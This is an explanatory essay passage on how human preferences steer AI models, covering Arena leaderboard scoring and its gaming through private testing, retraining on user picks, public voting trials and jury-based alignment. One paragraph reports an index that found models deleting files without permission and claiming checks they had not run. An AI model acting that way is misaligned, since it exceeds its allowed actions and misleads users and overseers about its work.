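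They call their process "convergent", in the engineering sense, because faults such as needless refusals rose in some versions and then fell again. The people in the tests didn't know they were helping to choose a version, and nobody asked them whether they approved of a chatbot designed to make them chat more.

### How the Arena leaderboard works

People who use the leaderboard now called Arena at least know they are voting. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. It reported more than 5 million monthly users when it took its present name.

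The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into scores on the scale used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%. The formula accounts for each opponent's strength, so two models can be compared even if they have never been matched directly.

Voters also respond to presentation. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the formula as if they were extra players with their own scores. They measured length by dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Comparing an answer of 520 units with one of 500 gives only 0.02, while comparing 40 with 20 gives 0.33. Any part of a model's success that extra length explains no longer counts towards the model's own score.

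Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But the correction can penalise a model unfairly, because an answer may need the extra length to explain something properly.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, did the same for tone in 2025. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though tone mattered much less than length once the formula included both. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was among the models that fell in the ranking after this correction. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena had just said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version for human preference. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

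### The best of 27 tries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Developers could test such models anonymously, see the scores, and publish only the one they chose. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge that this gives them a stake in the dispute.

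Testing many versions raises the top score even if they are all equally good. Suppose every version's true score is 1,200, but luck in the voting gives each one either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal chances. A developer with one version gets 1,200 on average. With two versions, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one gets 1,210, so the higher score averages 0.75 × 1,210 + 0.25 × 1,190 = 1,205. With ten versions, the highest score is almost certain to be 1,210.

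Real errors vary more smoothly. Arena's scores in the study typically had a margin of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected advantage is:

| Equally good versions tested | Average advantage of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
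| 50 | 22 points |

A difference of twenty points on the leaderboard can change a model's rank considerably, though it hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

The study also found unequal access to the votes. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. Arena stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without telling their developers, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a separate experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related automatic test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

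Arena disputed much of this. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that the two scores for the Cohere model were within the margin of error. It also pointed out that the automatic test used an AI judge instead of voters. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes gives an advantage of about 11 points, which disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulation had suggested a far larger advantage, but they chose how much the simulated versions varied. They also report gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

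Arena's smaller figure is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone, since it assumes more precise scores than the table does. New votes also shrink a lucky lead, but slowly if the old votes still count. A lucky lead of 20 points after 2,000 votes would fall to 10 points after 2,000 new votes and to 5 after 6,000 new votes.

Arena had first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was rightly disappointed that this didn't address the study's point, because a developer who releases the luckiest of 27 models also has only one published score.

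The disagreement is harder to settle when the versions really do differ. A developer can use private tests to find the version that Arena's voters like best, and its advantage will persist in new votes because voters do prefer it. Arena's operators called optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing", as The Decoder reported. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena has the better argument if voters choose what they would endorse on reflection, but the experiments on flattery and the effects of length give reasons to doubt that they do.

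Arena has since changed some rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer who wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. But developers can still test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a strict limit on how many versions a developer can test at a time, such as three.

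### What developers do with the votes now

Arena has turned votes into a business. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The company also gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

Some of the votes now come from a model instead of people. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of past votes, which can rank a new model in under an hour. Developers can use it to shortlist versions before any human sees them. For models released after its training data ended in April, its rankings had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the human ones. When two models were more than 10 points apart, it picked the better one over 90% of the time.

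This resembles the food charity, which used a model of each participant to vote on donations the participant had never seen. But those participants had inspected and approved their models, while Arena's voters share one model and have no such say over it.

Arena says human preferences keep changing, and Meta's data show why the reward model needs new votes. A reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 51% of annotators' choices in live chats that December, barely better than guessing. After they added newer comparisons, accuracy rose to 67%. AutoEval has a much better record, but for ranking whole models, where errors in individual comparisons largely cancel out.

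Developers can also train directly on the votes. In October 2026, Arena reported using 5 million of them, together with written criteria, to train image generators. One reached second place on Arena's live leaderboard.

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking in which automated fact-checks count for 25% of the score and votes for the rest. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more. An average answer contained five checkable claims, and about 13% of the claims were false. Few voters would check five claims before voting, and a long answer full of facts can win a vote partly because it looks thorough.

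The problem grows when models carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. In October 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched an index that tracks unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work. The first results, from 90,000 sessions, included models that deleted files without permission or reported checks they hadn't run. A user who sees only the result could easily give it a thumbs-up.

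## What happens when a model is retrained again and again on what users pick

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew went wrong all at once, but a problem could also build up over many updates, none of which looks bad on its own. Researchers have studied this with mathematics and small experiments. In the basic setup, a model shows a user several outputs, the user picks one, and the developer trains the next model on the chosen outputs.

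Something like this already happens with pictures. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of one. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, contains pictures that users enlarged this way. Those users were choosing pictures for themselves and weren't trying to influence future models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) start from this example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, and add that web datasets already contain AI-generated pictures, many of which people selected before posting. A developer can therefore train on users' picks without planning to.

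### The choice rule and the update

Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it. When a user sees K outputs, the chance of picking the first one is

P(pick x₁) = e^r(x₁) / (e^r(x₁) + e^r(x₂) + … + e^r(x_K))

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The quantity e^r(x), called "appeal" here, is easier to work with than the reward r(x). If one output has twice the appeal of another, users who see the two side by side pick it twice as often.

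The developer trains the new model only on the picks. If training works perfectly, the new model produces each output exactly as often as users picked it. When K is very large, this gives

new share of x = old share of x × (appeal of x ÷ average appeal)

Outputs with above-average appeal become more common and the rest become rarer.

Suppose a model draws only two kinds of picture, A with an appeal of 2 and B with an appeal of 1, and 10% of its pictures are A. The average appeal is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so A's share grows to 0.1 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or 18%. The odds of getting A instead of B were 1 to 9 and are now 2 to 9, and they double again each round.

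| Rounds of retraining | A's share if users choose from very many pictures | A's share if users choose from two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 5 | 78% | 34% |
| 10 | 99% | 73% |

Real products show only a few outputs at a time, so the last column is more realistic. A grows more slowly there because 81% of the first pairs consist of two Bs, so the user has to pick a B. A still takes over eventually, even though users prefer B in a third of direct comparisons.

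### Why the average rises and the variety disappears

For very large K, the average appeal rises in each round by exactly the variance of appeal divided by the average. Variance measures how much the outputs differ in appeal, and picking can only improve the mix if there is a difference to act on. When A has 10% of the pictures, the variance is 0.09 and the average rises from 1.10 to 1.18. When A has half, the variance is 0.25 and the average rises from 1.50 to 1.67. When A has 99%, the variance is about 0.01 and the average barely moves. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

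(K − 1)/K × variance ÷ highest appeal

The average appeal can never exceed the highest appeal, so the gains must eventually shrink to zero. Since any variance in appeal guarantees a further gain, the variance must shrink to zero too, until all the model's outputs have the same appeal. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the remaining outputs are those with the highest appeal, in the proportions in which the first model produced them. Outputs that tie for the highest appeal all survive, but one with even slightly less appeal doesn't. Retraining can't add new outputs, so the highest appeal is the highest among outputs the first model could already produce.

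With very large K, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same model as one run of RLHF in which the penalty for straying from the starting model has strength 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one run with a tenth of the penalty that matches a single round, even though nobody built a reward model or decided to weaken a penalty.

### Original data as an anchor

A developer can slow or stop the takeover by adding the same original data to every training set. In the example, suppose half of each training set is the original mix, with 10% A, and the other half is users' picks. A's share then rises to 14% after one round and 23% after five, and settles at 25%. It stops there because users then pick A 40% of the time, and the average of 40% and 10% is 25%.

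The exact resting points follow from a formula in Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*.

| Original data in each training set | A's final share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% |

Anchoring the model to the original data protects variety, but it also favours whatever that data contained. When half the training data is original, three-quarters of the pictures are B, even though every user finds A twice as appealing. No number of picks can remove the influence of whoever assembled the original data. That influence may be worth accepting when the picks are unreliable, for instance because users reward flattery.

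Ferbach and colleagues prove that with an anchor, the average appeal still ends up higher than in the original data, and that the model stays close to that data if the picks make up a small enough part of the training set. For example, if users choose from four outputs and the developer adds one pick for every five original items, no output can become more than 2.5 times as common as it was in the original data.

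They did not prove that such a mixture settles down. Zhao and colleagues do, provided the original data make up more than (K − 1)/K of each training set, where K is the number of options shown to users. For a product that shows four pictures, that is more than 75%. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the process settles with less, and they find it odd that their proof for very large K needs a much weaker condition. The required share rises with K, although showing users more options should improve their picks rather than make the process harder to stabilise.

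They also prove that, without an anchor, a tiny change in rewards can completely change the final result. If A has an appeal of 1.001 and B an appeal of 1, A eventually takes over. If B's appeal were slightly higher than A's instead, B would take over. This happens slowly, though. A's odds would take almost 700 rounds to double, and few products will be retrained that many times.

### Planes, cats and ships

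Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including planes, cats and ships. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and the choice rule kept 2,500 for training. A classifier, a program that recognises what an image shows, stood in for the users.

When the picks favoured images that looked like planes, the model ended up drawing planes almost exclusively, as predicted. The result of a second test was more worrying. The picks favoured any image that the classifier recognised with confidence, whatever it showed, yet some classes still crowded out others because they were easier for the classifier to recognise. People who choose the clearest picture might likewise push out subjects that are hard to draw clearly.

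In a third test, real photographs made up two-thirds of each training set. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose, then levelled off.

Individual images didn't become less realistic in any of these tests, according to a standard measure. The loss of variety showed up only across the whole collection of images, which ordinary users never see, so someone who gets four good pictures of planes can't tell that the model no longer draws frogs.

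### When users want different things

Suppose 60% of users find A twice as appealing as B, and the other 40% find B twice as appealing as A. The outcome depends on how one describes this disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues treat it as random variation around a shared average, as standard reward models do. A's average appeal is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, while B's is 1.4, so A takes over completely.

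Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, assume two lasting groups instead. Each pick comes from a member of one group, who judges every output by that group's taste. Their formula gives a neat illustration, though they don't work through this case themselves. Let m be the share of users who prefer A two to one, and let p be A's share of the pictures. With very large K, A stops growing or shrinking when

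m × 2/(1 + p) + (1 − m) × 1/(2 − p) = 1

Here 1 + p is the average appeal of the pictures to A's supporters, and 2 − p is their average appeal to B's supporters. Apart from the case where A already has everything, the solution is

p = 3m − 1

This holds for m between one third and two thirds. If 60% of users prefer A, A settles at 80% of the pictures, and if more than two thirds prefer it, B disappears.

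A developer who looked only at the picks might wrongly conclude that nearly everyone likes A. Once A makes up 80% of the pictures, even B's supporters pick A two-thirds of the time, because A fills most of the screen.

Stronger preferences protect the minority better, as the same calculation shows:

| Each group's preference for its favourite | A's final share with 60% support | Support at which B disappears |
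|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 to 1 | 65% | 83% |
| 10 to 1 | 62% | 91% |

Falahati and colleagues prove that, in general, the further apart the groups' tastes are, the closer the final shares come to the sizes of the groups. They call this result a fair bargain, using a standard solution from game theory that maximises the weighted product of each side's gains. In this example, their fair split is 60 to 40 however strong the preferences are. The process reaches that split only when preferences are very strong, and when they are mild the majority gets far more than its share.

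A compromise can also drive out both favourites. Suppose a third picture, C, has an appeal of 1.7 to everybody. Under the same formula, C takes over completely, although it is nobody's first choice. The Borda count rewards broad acceptance in a similar way, but retraining also eliminates the favourites. Falahati and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation, where the model kept both groups' favourites if they were far apart but collapsed to a point in between if they were close.

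They also ran tests on CIFAR-10 with two sets of simulated preferences. They measured the variety of classes as entropy, which converts to the number of equally common classes with the same entropy.

| Share of picks by the smaller group | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 |

A minority of 30% had almost no lasting effect. With five groups of equal size, the figure rose to 5.4, so many groups help if none dominates. The title's claim that such models don't have to collapse is correct, but avoiding collapse depends on the groups being fairly balanced or having strong preferences.

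### When the company picks first

Users normally choose from outputs that a company has already filtered. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) includes this filter in its model of repeated retraining. If the company and the public share some favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the company's preferences determine the range of outputs and the public chooses within it.

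For instance, a company might like formal answers best while its users like jokes best. If the users prefer short formal answers to long ones, the model ends up giving short, formal answers, so the users' picks affect only the length.

This result follows partly from the researchers' assumption that the new model matches the company's selection exactly. If the two filters had equal weight, outputs with the highest combined appeal would prevail, and a joke the company could tolerate might survive. Still, companies do usually decide what reaches users.

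They also prove that, when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this type can have all of the following properties:

- It keeps the outputs that only the company loves as well as those that only the public loves.
- It gives both sides equal influence.
- It reaches the same result wherever it starts.

A developer has to give up at least one of these, and users who click on pictures get no say in which.

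### Models that feed each other

Many models now train partly on other models' outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two such models still stabilise if both use enough real data. But when one model's users pick more, that model is no longer guaranteed to move closer to what they want.

They showed this with two image generators, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and one with simulated users who liked cool colours. Each training set was half real photographs and half picked images, some of which came from the other model. They then added 2,000 picked images to each of the warm model's training sets. The extra images improved the warm model's score with its own users when at most 30% of its AI-generated data came from the cool model, but lowered the score in the test where that share was higher.

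The extra picks included images from the other model, so they could pull the warm model towards cool colours. They also reduced real photographs from 50% of its training set to 40%, which may have contributed. It is also mathematically possible that the added picks push in the right direction but the two models' reactions to each other reverse the effect. In that case, users would make a model worse by accurately choosing what they like.

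### When users come to like what they get

The analyses so far assume that users' tastes stay the same while the model changes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead assume that tastes move a small step in each round towards the average of what the model produces. This is reasonable, since they cite evidence that people's opinions shift after using biased writing assistants, but the size of the step is a guess.

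Suppose users like A and B equally, and 60% of the pictures are A. If tastes are fixed, the shares stay at 60% and 40%. If tastes drift, users get used to A and pick it slightly more often, so the next model draws more of it, and users get even more used to it. Wei and colleagues prove that when a model trains only on users' picks, any output with a large enough early lead in both the model and users' tastes takes over. With enough reference data (their term for a fixed set such as the original photographs), the process settles at the same point wherever it starts.

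In a CIFAR-10 test where tastes initially favoured planes, the share of images showing planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When tastes initially favoured cats, the images shifted towards cats instead. In both cases, the classes stayed close to equal when 90% of each training set was reference data.

This experiment is weaker evidence about drift than it seems. The simulated users preferred planes from the start, and their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round. Planes would probably have won with fixed tastes too, as they did in 2024. The theory is a stronger reason to think that drift matters.

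The proof requires far more reference data than the experiment needed. At the strength of preference used in the experiment, picked images would have to make up less than a billionth of the training set to meet the proof's conditions, whereas 10% worked in the experiment. Wei and colleagues accept that their limits describe the worst case. So we know that some amount of reference data is enough, but the theory gives no useful figure for a real product.

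The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the images. When reference data split equally among all ten classes made up half of each training set, these four ended with 5.9% to 7.7% each. A mix designed to protect them kept all four above 8%, even though reference data made up only a third of each training set. The designed mix cost about 7% more than the failed equal mix because the researchers assumed that images of the protected classes were expensive to collect. An equal mix large enough to work would have cost about 50% more than the designed one.

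That is a practical tool, but somebody has to decide which classes deserve protection. This decision hardly matters for classes like frogs and trucks, but a developer ought to consult people when the classes are languages, religions or political views.

### Malicious picks

A rival company could pay people to pick bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) finds that under certain conditions the model still ends up producing what genuine users prefer, but that well-designed attacks can pull it away from their preferences.

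In the example with A and B, suppose genuine users all find A twice as appealing, while attackers always pick B. With very large K, if attackers make 10% of the picks, B stays at 20% of the pictures permanently. If they make 25%, it stays at half. Genuine users' mild preferences make this easier, because genuine users pick A only somewhat more often than chance, while attackers pick B every time. Reference data limits the damage here too, but it also limits what genuine users can achieve.

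### How close is this to a real product?

The mathematics leaves out several things that would slow the loss of variety. Developers rarely train on picks alone, and the usual RLHF penalty keeps the new model close to the one it started from. People also keep producing new writing and photographs, some of which end up in training data. Real training is imperfect, so a new model never matches the picks exactly, though it isn't clear whether the errors would preserve variety or destroy it in some other way.

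The basic formulas leave out users' requests, so they allow for a model that draws only planes, which would be useless to someone who needs a cat. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same results apply separately to each request. A user can still ask for a cat, but the cats may all come out looking alike. The greater danger for real products is therefore that the model makes the same choice every time about whatever users leave unspecified, such as the breed of the cat or the tone of an answer, rather than that whole subjects vanish.

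Other omissions make the theory too optimistic. It assumes that picks reveal what users like, apart from some randomness. But users may enlarge a picture to inspect a flaw in it. The people who pick may also differ from everyone else. Ferbach and colleagues note that the makers of one dataset of rated AI pictures warned that their raters lacked diversity and came mostly from rich Western countries. Training on those raters' picks would move the model towards their tastes for all its users.

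None of the CIFAR-10 experiments involved real people. They show that the algebra still holds when training is imperfect and the images are real, but they can't show how people pick or how quickly their tastes change. I trust the direction of these results much more than the speeds.

### A settled model that nobody chose

These models converge in the engineering sense, but users could still dislike the result, because each pick compares a few outputs rather than whole models. Someone who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla two times out of three doesn't want the shop to stop selling vanilla. Without an anchor, the process treats their choices as if they did, and it never gives them an opportunity to object.

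The picks also become less informative as the model settles. If every picture is A, users who love A and users who miss B produce the same data. A developer might mistake the lack of change for satisfaction, when the model no longer offers any alternative that dissatisfied users could pick.

The problem is harder when users' tastes drift. Users who have grown used to planes may sincerely say they are happy with a model that draws planes, but they would have said the same about cats if the model had started out drawing more cats. It would be patronising to dismiss their approval, but it can't justify the retraining that led to it, because almost any course of retraining would have won the same approval.

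A better test would be to show people a large, random set of outputs from the first model and another from the latest, and ask them which model they would rather keep. It would work best if some of them had never used either model, since their tastes would not have shifted as the model changed. Users could also see what had disappeared from the outputs, which they can't learn from the few that appear on their own screens.

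## Voting on updates as values change: a public trial and a proposed standing jury

Choosing between outputs doesn't let people say how the next version of a model should differ from the current one. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) present Inclusive.AI, a website they built where members of the public discuss a model's behaviour and then vote on how to update it.

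### A vote on the next update

The 114 participants lived in the United States, already used generative AI, and received $30 each. They considered how a chatbot should interpret political videos. The website showed them a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate along with ChatGPT's account of it. A chatbot asked whether they found the account useful and what they would have wanted instead. They then discussed it in groups and had 48 hours to vote on four options: provide more specific facts, analyse the speakers' emotions, add a way for users to give feedback, or keep the model as it was.

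The researchers chose these options after a pilot study, so participants could discuss other ideas but couldn't add them to the ballot. One person wanted false claims in the video marked in red and true ones in green. The option "more specific facts" might cover that request, but it would give a developer a much less clear instruction.

Each participant voted under one of four schemes. In weighted voting, people divide their tokens among the options and each token is a vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens spent, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 9 tokens give 3. People can still give more votes to an option they care about, but each extra vote takes more tokens than the last. Everyone had equal voting power under two of the schemes, while under the other two a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early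 adopters.

In a group of 30, that means six people each have 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. If everyone spends all their tokens on one option, those six control 80% of a weighted vote. Under quadratic voting, where votes are the square root of tokens spent, each of them has only four times as many votes as an ordinary participant, but together they still control half.

The table shows how the average participant divided their tokens. The rows don't add up to 100%, presumably because some people left tokens unspent.

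| Scheme | People | More facts | Speakers' emotions | User feedback | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 29 | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 power | 30 | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Weighted, equal power | 27 | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted, 20/80 power | 28 | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

All four groups ranked the options in the same order. Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, and that early adopters narrowed the gap between the second and third options. These figures don't support either claim well. They count every participant equally, regardless of how many tokens each held, so they can't show the effect of the early adopters' extra power. Each group also had fewer than 31 people, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

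### Fairness, influence and an unchanged model

Participants' average satisfaction with the process was between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 under every scheme, and highest under quadratic voting with unequal power. People with equal voting power rated the process about 0.8 points higher for political equality. Quadratic voting and equal power were each linked to more trust in the process and less worry about unexpected outcomes, by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Nearly all of this benefit appears to have come from combining the two.

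Republicans felt more strongly than Democrats that they could help to shape generative AI, by about half a point. But each participant tried only one scheme, so the ratings are different people's impressions of different votes. Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person, one vote would have. That may be true, but none of the groups used one person, one vote.

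The researchers report no change to any model. The chatbot belonged to OpenAI, and the vote did not bind the company. Some participants doubted that a developer would carry out their decision, and Sharma and colleagues suggest government guidelines and audits to make sure developers do. The website recorded votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so anyone could check the count.

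Sharma and colleagues would like to build the system into products such as ChatGPT, where a "Challenge this Response" button would open a discussion and then a vote on improvements. One participant said that ChatGPT should hold such votes from time to time. The votes would need to be repeated because each one records only what people think at the time.

### A jury with replaceable members

Repeating a large public exercise whenever opinion shifts would be expensive. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep AI systems up to date with public opinion. It aims to prevent "value lock-in", where an AI system keeps applying the values from when its developers trained it. Like the food charity's system, the proposal gives each person a model that votes on their behalf, but its models share most of their parts, so a new person needs to answer only a few questions.

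1. **Shared components.** Developers use a large set of comparisons from many people to train several reward components. Each component scores an answer on something that affects people's choices.
2. **Personal weights.** Each person gets a short list of weights, one per component. With K components, person n's score for answer x is R_n(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + w_K V_K(x), where V₁(x) is the answer's score on the first component and w₁ is the person's weight for it.
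3. **A jury vote.** The chatbot writes several candidate answers. Each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.
4. **New jurors.** As values change, developers recruit new people and fit weights for them, leaving the components as they are.

One example is the question of whether children should always obey their parents. The answers below and their scores come from Freedman's test materials, but the two jurors are invented. Juror 1 weights care at 0.2 and authority at 1. Juror 2 weights care at 1 and authority at −0.5. Neither gives any weight to the other components.

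| Answer | Care | Authority | Juror 1's score | Juror 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, blind obedience leaves children defenceless | +2 | −1 | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| Largely yes for the youngest, who can't judge danger | +2 | +1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Yes, God placed the parent over the child | −1 | +2 | 1.8 | −2.0 |

The two jurors have opposite favourites, but both rank the middle answer second. Whether it wins depends on the other jurors' votes and the voting rule.

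To fit a new juror, the developer shows them pairs of answers and looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all pairs of log(1 + e^−(R(chosen) − R(rejected))) + λ × (w₁² + … + w_K²)

The first part comes from the Bradley-Terry formula and is small when the weights predict the person's choices well. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, the weights would grow without limit for a person whose few answers fitted the model perfectly. Only a few numbers change, so the calculation is quick and needs little data.

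### Jurors from three centuries

Nobody can survey people who haven't been born yet, so Freedman tested the method on the past, using simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. A language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the candidate answers, and two fresh copies of it rated them. Freedman also skipped the first step, learning the components from data, and instead used six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

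Freedman chose by hand how much the simulated people from each century cared about each concern. Every century had two camps, such as a traditionalist majority and a reformist minority in the 16th. Each simulated person answered 20 comparisons, and the fitted models ranked new pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Juries of 30 voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman repeated this with 200 randomly drawn juries of each kind.

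The ballots were counted under four voting rules. Plurality picks the answer with the most first choices. Instant runoff removes the answer with the fewest first choices, passes those votes to each juror's next choice, and repeats. Copeland compares the answers two at a time and picks the one with the most wins. The fourth rule was the Borda count. The table shows the most frequent winner on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men.

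| Jury | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No, men should rule | No, men should rule |
| 20th century | Extend the vote to women in orderly steps | Extend the vote to women in orderly steps |
| 21st century | Yes, the very same rights | Yes, the very same rights |
| Ten jurors from each | No, men should rule | Extend the vote to women in orderly steps |

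The voting rule determined whether the mixed jury's winning answer gave women the vote. The jury's members also disagreed about marriage, and the rules split the same way on that question. All four rules produced the same winning answer in seven of nine cases for single-century juries, but in only one of three for the mixed jury.

That one case was witchcraft, where the mixed jury wanted the state to try the accused under every rule. The 20th-century jury did too, which is absurd. The weights record how much people care about things like purity and authority, but not what they believe about the world. Most people in the 20th century could oppose witch trials without having weaker moral concerns, because they didn't think the accused had magical powers. Much moral change probably comes from changes in belief like this, which these six weights can't represent.

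Freedman acknowledges that the century profiles aren't based on historical data, and that the single-century winners largely follow from how the profiles were set up. The test shows that the pieces work together and that 20 comparisons can recover a simulated person's weights fairly well. Real people are less consistent than simulated ones, and their values may not fit six categories.

### How far behind a jury can fall

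Freedman also works out how closely a jury could follow a changing population if the developer kept renewing it. In each period the developer recruits N new jurors and drops the oldest group, so that the jury always consists of the last ω groups. The distance between the jury's values and the population's current values is then at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2

Estimation error is how far the jurors' fitted weights are from their true ones, on average. Sampling error is how far the jurors' true values are from those of the populations they came from. The last term measures how out of date the jury is, where δ is the most that the population's values can move in one period. The newest group is up to date, the one before it is at most δ behind, and the one before that at most 2δ, so the average over ω groups is at most (ω − 1) × δ / 2. If δ is 0.02, keeping five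 groups adds at most 0.04 to the error, and keeping twenty adds at most 0.19.

Keeping more groups makes the jury larger, which reduces sampling error, but also makes it older. The error falls slowly as the jury grows. At the rate Freedman gives, halving it with six components takes more than 32 times as many jurors.

The proof is sound, but a small error in values doesn't guarantee the right decision, because a slight shift can change the winner of a close vote. The proof also measures people's values only by the components the developer already has. If nobody in the original data let animal suffering affect their choices, no component would track it, and later jurors who cared deeply about it would get weights that left it out. The error bound wouldn't include this mistake, because it defines a person's true values as the closest match the existing components can give.

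Renewing the jury also doesn't settle whether a model should follow every change in people's values. A renewed jury would reflect a population's shift towards cruelty as readily as a shift towards kindness. If people had come to like certain answers because the chatbot kept giving them, new jurors would vote for more of them.

### Ordinary training already has a voting rule

Developers who train a reward model in the usual way are in effect choosing a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that such a reward model puts answers in the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

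*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an equation that helps to explain why. An answer's average win rate is how often people prefer it to the other answers. Training adjusts the scores until the win rates they predict match the real ones, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing too large. An answer with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher score. A Borda count adds up the same wins without dividing by the number of contests.

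As in the food charity's vote, each comparison counts the same however much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80% of users lost 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grant and 20% gained 10 points, mentioning it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points but lose 80% of comparisons.

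A better algorithm can't fix this in general, because comparisons alone don't contain enough information to work out average satisfaction. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this holds even with two people, two answers and unlimited data. Quadratic voting is one attempt to collect the missing information about how strongly people care, since a poorer student could spend every token on the grant. Freedman's jury discards that information because the vote uses only the order of each juror's scores.

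Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where people's judgments conflict. They tested it on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13%. A developer could also use wide ranges to find the questions on which to consult people properly.

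*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a training method's average satisfaction can fall below the best possible in the worst case. It recommends Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. The method's guarantee depends on how consistently people choose. If they pick their least favourite option over their favourite only 1% of the time, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about 2.34 times what this method achieves. No method can guarantee much better from comparisons alone, and the results for RLHF were worse.

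### Too many copies of one answer

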